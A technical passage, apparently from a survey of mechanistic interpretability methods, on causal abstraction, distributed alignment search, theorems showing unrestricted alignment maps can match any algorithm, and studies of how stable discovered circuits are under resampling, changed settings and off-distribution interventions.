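An interchange intervention can separate the two algorithms, for example with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (5, 4, 6) as the source input. In the source run, S is 9 and T is 10. Setting S to 9 in the base run makes the S algorithm output 9 + 3 = 12, while setting T to 10 makes the T algorithm output 1 + 10 = 11. The researcher then copies the activations that seem to hold a partial sum from the network's source run into its base run. An output of 12 supports the S algorithm, and an output of 11 supports the T algorithm.

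If the output is 12, the two routes in the third condition give the same result. Swapping the activations and then translating gives S = 9 and an output of 12. Translating the unmodified base run first gives S = 3 and an output of 6, and setting S to 9 then changes the output to 12.

IIA is the share of such tests that the network passes. It uses only values that some input produces, and Sutter and colleagues call a match under this limit "input-restricted". Researchers look for this kind of match in practice.

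### Distributed alignment search

Early work on causal abstraction in networks assumed that each variable had neurons of its own. Because networks often spread information over many neurons, Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the variables in a new set of coordinates. The alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of other numbers. For example, it might replace the values of two neurons with their sum and their difference. The search works as follows:

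1. Choose a layer and decide how many of the new coordinates each variable gets.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, work out what the algorithm outputs after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs and apply φ. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, convert back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust φ by gradient descent so that the network gives the algorithm's output more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.
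5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

DAS uses only the final output, so it doesn't directly test whether the coordinate for S contains x + y. It also trains the map to produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. A high IIA therefore shows that training can find a suitable map, but some of that accuracy may come from the map rather than the network.

### One network, two perfect matches

Even a very simple map φ can match one network to both addition algorithms. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons that hold x, y and z, and an output that adds them. If φ replaces the first two neurons with their sum and difference, these are 3 and −1 on the base input. Swapping in the source's sum of 9 and converting back gives neuron values of 4, 5 and 3, so the network outputs 12, matching the S algorithm. If φ instead uses the sum and difference of the last two neurons, swapping in the source's sum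 of 10 gives 1, 4.5 and 5.5, so the network outputs 11, matching the T algorithm. The same arithmetic works for every pair of inputs, so both algorithms have an IIA of 100%.

This network stores three numbers and adds them in one step, without ever computing a partial sum. The tests show that the output depends on x and y only through their sum, and on y and z only through theirs, but they don't support the stronger claim that the network first adds x and y.

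If a network's hidden layer holds only x + y and z, no alignment map, however flexible, can find T in that layer. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations there, but after a swap that sets T to 10, the T algorithm outputs 11 for the first input and 12 for the second. The layer has lost information that the T algorithm needs, which rules the algorithm out.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that if no layer loses information in this way, and four other assumptions hold, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. A match here means an input-restricted causal abstraction, where the alignment map is allowed to be any invertible function that acts on one layer at a time.

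| Assumption | When it holds or fails |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, meaning one could list them one after another. | It holds for text and digital images, but not for vectors of arbitrary real numbers. |
| No layer gives two different inputs the same activations. | Narrow layers and some activation functions can violate it. Transformers with random initial weights satisfy it with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. |
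| At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes it the network's clear first choice. | It can fail for models with large vocabularies, though apparently seldom in practice. |
| The network has a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and one to spare in every layer. | It fails if the network is too small for the algorithm. |
| The network solves the task. | It fails for untrained networks. |

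The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation vectors occur in a layer, and each comes from a single input. The real numbers are uncountable, so one can choose φ such that each coordinate alone identifies the whole vector. The coordinate assigned to S then determines x + y, and a spare coordinate preserves all the other information.

A swap combines coordinates from different runs. Each coordinate identifies the run it came from, so the combination never occurs in an ordinary run, and we can choose which activation vector it represents. For the base and source inputs above, the S algorithm requires an output of 12. By assumption, some activation vector makes the network output 12, and because the network is continuous, so do all vectors close enough to it. There are uncountably many such vectors and only countably many are already in use, so we can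 always pick an unused one and have the inverse map φ⁻¹ send the combination to it. To match the T algorithm, we pick vectors that lead to 11 instead.

An alignment map built like this is an infinite lookup table. The table contains all the reasoning about partial sums, and the network only turns the chosen vector into an output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

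### Matching networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to see how much of this happens with maps that can be trained in practice. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search selects which ones to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations. The non-linear map is an invertible neural network.

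Their main task was hierarchical equality. The network receives four short vectors and has to say whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. A small three-layer MLP learned this with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, algorithms that compute one or both of the equalities as intermediate steps matched the earlier layers well, but IIA fell substantially in the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. Someone using only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer represents the equalities in the third layer.

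One algorithm, which copies the first vector into a variable and computes the answer from there, did not match the network well under any of the maps tested. Its IIA stayed at around 50%, about what guessing between two answers would give. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the information but the non-linear map was too small to use it. The theorem guarantees a match under some map, but that map may be much larger than the ones people train.

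The most flexible maps also achieved an IIA of more than 80% on an untrained MLP with random weights. Simpler maps reached a similar IIA as training went on.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm had one inner variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair, and it outputs the other name. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, yet with non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it, perhaps because their activations had become harder for the map to use.

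Sutter and colleagues also tested the largest model at different points in training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an alignment map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

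The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task, and the definition of causal abstraction excludes them for the same reason. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the model gives its own answer, which is usually wrong. IIA doesn't detect this because its tests move activations between different inputs. Measuring the network's ordinary accuracy alongside IIA is useful for identifying networks that fail at the task, but it doesn't help to choose between algorithms for a network that succeeds.

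A better check is to test the alignment map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, IIA was low. The maps had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set did not expose the problem. An algorithm such as "output the name that wasn't repeated" works for any name, and it is reasonable to expect the same of a map that is supposed to identify that algorithm.

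### What linear maps assume

Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the lookup table. An orthogonal matrix for a layer with 16 neurons has only 120 adjustable numbers and applies the same transformation to every input, so it can't send each combination of coordinates to a separately chosen vector.

A linear search relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as lines and planes through the space of activations. If a network encodes a variable in a curved way, a linear search may miss it, and a low IIA would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use the variable. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings, including in recurrent networks that store sequences.

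A linear map can handle some of the best-known examples of variables that no single direction captures. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the circle lies in a plane, it fits into two coordinates, and a linear map can swap both at once. A linear map fails only when no set of coordinates isolates the variable.

Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss what the network does if they use only linear maps, but they learn almost nothing from a match if the maps are unrestricted. They have no agreed way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers met the same difficulty with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. A complex probe can memorise the answers, and researchers proposed various controls for this without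 settling on one.

A method that assumes the linear representation hypothesis can't easily test it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the hypothesis for IOI because the linear maps tracked the model's accuracy during training, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear maps' IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly.

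Linear maps don't guarantee a unique algorithm either. The network that stores x, y and z matched both the S and T algorithms with orthogonal maps, provided each sum and difference is divided by √2. Requiring linearity removes the matches that depend on a lookup table but leaves those that come from the structure of the task, such as addition giving the same total in any order.

### When do two networks run the same algorithm?

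Sun and Toneva found a related problem when they tried to define what it means for two networks to share an interpretation. They define an interpretation as an algorithm at a chosen level of description, meaning a chosen set of variables. One could try to avoid choosing a level by saying that two networks run the same algorithm if their descriptions match at some level.

They proved that this definition can't distinguish between language models that give the same outputs on a set of inputs, whatever happens inside them. Each model can be described as a single step from input to output, and at that level they are identical, so they count as running the same algorithm. For the addition task, this description is "three numbers in, their total out", which fits both the S and T algorithms.

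Two more parts of their theorem show that ruling out the one-step description isn't enough. First, for any two such models, one can build a third that runs both in parallel and averages their outputs, so that both are abstractions of it. The proof allows interventions only on the inputs and outputs, so it never tests the parts where the models differ. Second, if each model's circuit contains a variable that never affects the output, one can translate the circuits directly into each other. An invertible function exists between lists of real numbers of any two lengths, so a single unused variable can hold the contents of a whole circuit. Such a function would be wildly discontinuous, much like the lookup table in the other proof.

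Sutter and colleagues' theorem fixes the algorithm's variables but leaves the alignment map free. Sun and Toneva's theorem leaves both free, and their remedy is to specify the variables and a permitted class of maps before comparing interpretations. An implementation of an interpretation is any setting of the network's internal functions that the interpretation matches under a permitted map. The distance between two interpretations is the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other, so equivalent interpretations are at distance zero.

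This definition makes it possible to compare networks without knowing what algorithm they run. Sun and Toneva call their measure congruity. They make a variant of network 1 by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether network 1's activations resemble the variant's more than network 2's. They do the same starting from network 2, and repeat both comparisons many times. If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, and congruity is near 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

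Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers of various sizes for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

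For IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The IOI result is weaker evidence than the list task result, because models in the same family share training data and architecture, which could also make their activations similar. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high congruity.

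Sun and Toneva's bounds show when similar activations imply similar interpretations. The distance between two networks' interpretations is at most the sum of the difference between their representations, the spread of each interpretation's implementations, and some error terms. A vague interpretation has many very different implementations, so the bound is large even if the representations are identical. A detailed interpretation makes the bound tighter, but fewer networks share it.

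### Saying what the evidence identifies

These theorems show how much depends on choices that researchers often leave unstated. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that every claim about a network's internals should come with three specifications:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question;
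- the intervention class, which is the set of manipulations that the claim is about;
- the equivalence class of explanations that remain.

For the network that stores x, y and z, the estimand could be the output on the base input when a partial sum is set to its value on the source input. The intervention class is then swaps of one coordinate under orthogonal maps. The equivalence class contains both the S and T algorithms, and a report that states this is accurate.

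Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the evidence they need, using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung covers associations, such as a link between a model's activations and whether it will refuse a request. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as an increase in refusals after changing those activations. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered.

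In their view, counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about changing specific activations, because researchers can make the change, rerun the network on the same prompt and observe the effect. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out what the model would have done if it had judged the request to be harmful, researchers need to know which activations represent that judgement, which again raises the problem of choosing an alignment map.

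In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence. That fraction depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", since most papers don't state an estimand.

### When data can identify the variables

Causal representation learning has theorems about when data determine hidden variables. It assumes that hidden variables c, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, generate the observations through an unknown function. A typical theorem gives conditions under which one can recover c up to order and scale, so the recovered variables may be in a different order or in different units, but they are never mixed together.

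Some such conditions are necessary. Suppose r encodes data x as a list of variables and q decodes them again. For any invertible function a,

q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

so one can remix the variables with a⁻¹, undo this in the decoder, and reconstruct the data equally well. A low reconstruction error therefore can't show that a variable stands for sentiment alone rather than a blend of sentiment and topic.

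Joshi and colleagues cite two positive results. Lachapelle and colleagues showed in 2022 that the variables are identifiable if they occur in sufficiently varied contexts. Sparse shift autoencoders, introduced in 2025, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the pairs are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

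This reasoning suggests that, in the network that stores x, y and z, input pairs that differ in only one number would favour x, y and z over S and T as descriptions of what the layer stores. But pairs in which x + y changes while x − y and z stay fixed would favour S. Using the data this way replaces an assumption about the map with an assumption about which things vary separately, and researchers can at least check the second assumption by looking at the data.

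These results identify variables, whereas an algorithm also specifies how later steps use them, and researchers would still need interventions to establish that.

How precisely one must identify the variables depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying each variable separately, but for steering it may be enough to identify the subspace that a group of related variables occupies. In the adding network, someone who only wants to raise the total by 6 can do it through either S or T without knowing that the network computes neither.

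## How much does a circuit change when the data or the settings change?

Researchers often run a circuit search once, with one dataset and one choice of settings, and report the resulting circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026), Méloux and colleagues reran the search many times to see how much of the circuit stayed the same. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a year with a later one. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained further to follow instructions.

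### Measuring overlap

The Jaccard index is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. If two 20-edge circuits share 14 edges, they contain 26 different edges between them and score 14/26, or about 0.54. Scores range from 0 for circuits with no edge in common to 1 for identical circuits. Two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would share about 0.01 edges on average, so even a score of 0.1 is far above chance.

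The index also depends on the sizes of the circuits. On IOI, one setting gave a 7-edge circuit for Llama-3.2-1B and another gave a 448-edge circuit. Their overlap was only 0.016, even though the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one (7/448 ≈ 0.016).

### Variation between inputs

Even exact patching scores vary from one input to the next. Méloux and colleagues computed them for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's standard deviations were generally smaller than those of the exact scores, but its means were smaller by a larger factor.

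An edge matters more on some sentences than on others, but this doesn't necessarily make a circuit unstable. The search averages each edge's effect over many inputs, so the circuit's stability depends on how many edges have average effects near the threshold.

### New samples, new datasets and new wording

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each task, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared the circuits in pairs. They did the same with new datasets of the same kind and with paraphrased prompts. Each cell in the table below gives the average overlap, then the circuit error.

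| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.88 / 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.18 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.01 |
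| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.74 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.06 | – |

The mean overlap was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. The paraphrase mean excludes subject–verb agreement, because those prompts were too simple to paraphrase. For the five combinations that appear in all three columns, the means are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

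The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement is probably trivial. On this task, nearly every setting gave a one-edge circuit, and two such circuits can only match completely or not at all. Without this row, the bootstrap mean is 0.50.

A circuit can be stable and still match the full model poorly. Across bootstrap resamples, the Llama models' agreement circuits overlapped by about two thirds, but they gave a different answer from the full model on at least 75% of inputs. The Greater-Than circuits overlapped much less, yet their error was only 21%.

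Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than switching to a new one, which is odd because the sampling error should be similar if the datasets are equally large. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But the two experiments probably differed in some other way too. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap but only 0.15 on new datasets, and resampling alone is unlikely to make circuits that much worse. The comparison therefore doesn't show which kind of change matters more.

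The Llama circuits were less stable than those of GPT-2 small, and further training to follow instructions made little difference. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that circuit discovery gets harder in larger models, but a comparison of one small model with two closely related larger ones is weak evidence for a trend.

By contrast, *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit, reports that EAP, EAP-IG and a related method give highly stable circuits across resamples. Both findings may be right, because how much the circuits overlap depends on the task, the size of the circuit and the amount of data.

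The 0.799 under paraphrase also seems high given the results in a preprint by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 agreement sentences built from different templates. The circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The results may still be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues found one circuit per dataset and didn't paraphrase the agreement task. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the averaged circuit can be stable even though no single sentence uses all of it.

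The 30 templates in Wu and colleagues' agreement dataset formed only two clear groups. Yet they conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways. That would follow if new templates kept requiring new circuits.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and compared seven combinations of settings on the instruction-following Llama model. They varied the estimator, how scores were combined (by sum or median) and where the replacement activations came from (corrupted inputs or averages). For each task, they chose one of the seven circuits as the median and measured how much the others overlapped with it.

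On Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 edges and came from EAP-IG with summed scores and average activations. Switching to median scores and corrupted activations gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the first, an overlap of 0.086.

This comparison changes both the replacement activations and how the search combined the scores, but the other results show that how the scores were combined mattered more. Changing only the replacement activations gave 16 edges, all among the 28, for an overlap of 16/28, or 0.571. The 10-edge circuit differs from this 16-edge one only in how the search combined the scores. Because all 16 edges are among the 28, the two circuits can share at most three edges, for an overlap of at most 3/23, or 0.13.

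On IOI, an estimator that uses the gradient at only the clean and corrupted inputs found a circuit that shared one edge with the median circuit, an overlap of 0.071. That comparison also changes a second setting. Circuits for subject–verb agreement were much less sensitive, and all of them had an overlap of more than 0.5 with the median circuit for that task.

Some edges appear under most settings. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together to produce 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most common edge, from the next-to-last MLP to the logits, was in 91.5% of the circuits, and the fiftieth most common was in about half.

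*CIRCUS* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 25 configurations. Only 2.5% of the edges were in every circuit, and their average influence was about 70 times that of edges found in only one. This suggests a stable core with a changing periphery, which the Jaccard index can't show because it counts all edges equally. But an edge's stability correlated only weakly (0.29) with the effect of ablating it, so the most stable edges aren't necessarily the most important.

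The strength of the corruption also matters. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They point out that changing the amplitude changes the question, since the components that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that matter under a large one. More data can't remove this variation, and two researchers who choose different amplitudes can find different circuits and both be correct.

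### Does an unstable circuit mean a non-unique one?

Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-uniqueness but doesn't prove it. Sampling error and the approximations in EAP can also change a circuit. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps under the bootstrap sometimes clustered around several values. This could happen if the search switched between a few distinct circuits, or if a few edges were near the threshold.

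Using more data can help explain why circuits are unstable, because it reduces sampling error but doesn't remove non-uniqueness. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated the circuit search in vision transformers with increasing amounts of data and recorded how often each edge appeared. The circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew, so at least some of the instability came from having too little data.

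Two different circuits that both reproduce the model's behaviour well would be stronger evidence for non-uniqueness, but most comparisons between settings in the instruction-following Llama model don't provide such a pair. On IOI, the five circuits that used corrupted activations had only 3 to 12 edges, and all disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs. Low overlap between circuits that fail this often is weak evidence about whether a faithful circuit would be unique.

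The Greater-Than circuits look better, with an error of about 20%, but there is reason to doubt them too. The five that used corrupted activations had between 10 and 23 edges, yet they all had the same error and KL divergence from the full model, to two significant figures. The IOI circuits also matched one another. We would expect this if the circuits had almost no influence and the corrupted activations outside them determined the output. Testing an empty circuit would help settle this, since it should score about the same if that explanation is right.

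### A proposed reporting standard

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a circuit also report its average overlap and the variation in its error under bootstrap resampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and they want the field to discuss this threshold. Of the eight combinations in their bootstrap experiment, only the trivial one meets this threshold.

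A fixed overlap threshold is much stricter for small circuits. If two circuits have n edges each and differ by one swapped edge, their overlap is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is above 0.8 only if n is at least 10. Two 200-edge circuits can differ by 22 swapped edges and still have an overlap above 0.8. Researchers should therefore report circuit size along with overlap. They should also report circuit error, because the Llama agreement circuits show that an unfaithful circuit can come close to the threshold.

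Normalised faithfulness would be a poor substitute for circuit error here, because it can vary enormously between inputs for a reason unrelated to the circuit's quality. Suppose the model's output measure changes by 0.01 between the corrupted and clean inputs, while the circuit's changes by 0.21. The circuit's faithfulness is then 21, although the two outputs differ by 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extremely poor scores on individual sentences came from dividing by a number close to zero.

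The variance analysis covers only the EAP family of estimators. Méloux and colleagues argue that other methods face similar problems if they also average over a finite dataset and then select edges, though a different selection rule might be more stable.

### Estimators that vary less

Wu and colleagues propose an estimator called conductance-based EAP (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it computes gradients at several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

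score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (activation at step k+1 − activation at step k)

Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. The output changes by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. CEAP gives this value, but EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 1 by the average gradient of 3 and gives 3. If a second activation moves evenly from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 2, both methods correctly score it 2. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation higher, although the second has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks such effects correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. A transformer's output isn't generally such a sum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee correct rankings for transformers.

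They tested CEAP on four GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 inputs from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about equally faithful. This is encouraging, but four samples give only six pairs to compare. They also used 200 steps for both methods, while Hanna and colleagues found five sufficient for EAP-IG.

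The curvature correction from Zhang and Wang helps most near the cut-off, where it returned a misranked GPT-2 head to the top 20. But Zhang and colleagues caution that their own correction, which uses a few exact measurements, could estimate individual effects accurately without making the joint circuit faithful.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, also used the bootstrap during the search, to improve edge selection. They treat an edge score that keeps changing sign as a symptom of noise, since the edge seems to help the behaviour in one sample and hurt it in another.

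*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages over wording instead. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, takes five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, averages the gradients for each prompt, and ranks components by their share in the directions that the averages have in common. It doesn't need corrupted inputs to find a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The main experiments measure how well the top-ranked heads account for the model's performance, not whether the ranking stays the same with new paraphrases, so the claim of greater stability needs more direct evidence.

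### Stability across the parts of a task

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses "circuit stability" to mean something else, namely whether a model relies on the same components in different parts of a task. Sun doesn't apply a threshold to the edge scores, but keeps the whole effect map and calls it a soft circuit. Two maps are similar if they rank the edges in a similar order, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation. A model is ε-circuit stable if

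average correlation between two randomly chosen parts > ε

for every way of dividing the task that the researcher has chosen to consider. A swap between two borderline edges hardly affects this measure, because it changes only two ranks among tens of thousands.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, and made an effect map for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. With a minimum correlation of 0.6, the combinations formed about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. Reversing the lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun takes this as a sign that the model hasn't fully learned that addition works in either order.

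Low stability isn't always bad. In an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets doesn't change the answer. Yet in phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the brackets changed the effect map significantly and lowered accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should process expressions with and without them differently. Phi-1.5's effect maps also differed for these expressions, and the brackets affected its accuracy much less.

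Sun also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. On questions about sport, this increased accuracy and the correlation between effect maps in two larger models. Here Sun divided the questions at random, so the test measures sampling variation, much as the bootstrap does. Longer answers could also make the maps more similar because each score combines measurements from more tokens, even if the model's reasoning is no more consistent. These experiments show that stability and accuracy can change together, but not that making a circuit more stable would make a model more accurate.

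## Can the intervention itself favour the wrong circuit?

When researchers replace an activation, they may put the network into a state that no input produces. They then measure how the network behaves in that state, which may differ from how it behaves normally. A larger dataset can make the circuit more stable, but it can't correct an error that comes from the intervention, because more inputs only make the same measurement more precise.

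An intervention can produce a combination of activations that the network never normally produces, even if each inserted value is ordinary. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into a run on the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Activations fill such a box only if each neuron can take any of its values whatever values the others have.

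### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations away from natural ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they shifted activations by their average difference between two kinds of input, and replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of features). In another Llama-based model, they used a variant of DAS to swap variables. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into another. For all three interventions, the altered activations were further from a natural sample than other natural activations were.

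A large distance isn't necessarily a problem. A change in the null space of the next layer's weights has no effect on that layer's result. A change is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number, since 2 and 5 then have the same effect. But a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the steps in between, which matters if the claim is about those steps.

Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to show how an intervention can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B. Four activations, h1 to h4, feed three units, and each unit outputs 0 if its total is negative. The network answers A if the three outputs sum to more than 0. The patch adds the difference between the average A and B activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

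| Input | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, type 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, type 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, type 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, type 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, type 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, type 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patched inputs now give the intended answer, A, but for type 1 that answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. Unit 3 computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4, and the patch has set h4 to −0.5, although its natural values are 0 and 1.

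The same patch may change behaviour in untested situations. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 and a context signal both contribute to a third answer, C. With a context signal of 0.8, the patched type 1 input produces C, though no natural input does at that level. Below 0.75, the patch still appears to work.

Grant and colleagues' proposed correction adds a penalty to the training of a DAS alignment map:

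total loss = behavioural loss + ε · divergence penalty

The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped activation and the average natural activation on inputs that already have the variable values the swap is meant to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. On simulated data with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. When Grant and colleagues trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another, the maps trained with the penalty did better.

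They caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Another difficulty is that an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. In the tiny network above, the average A activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output 0 for it, so a swap that matched this target exactly would not produce the answer A.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

DAS copies only part of an activation, namely its component along one or more chosen directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even if the network doesn't use the direction in question. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

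base + (v·source − v·base) v

In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two inputs, but no later layer uses it. The output equals the second, which is 0 on both inputs. The source activation is (2, 0) and the base activation is (0, 0). If v is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, then v·source is √2 and v·base is 0, so the patched activation is (1, 1).

| What the researcher copies | Patched activation | Output |
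|---|---|---|
| the first coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| the second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| the whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| the component along (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| the component along (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1) | −1 |

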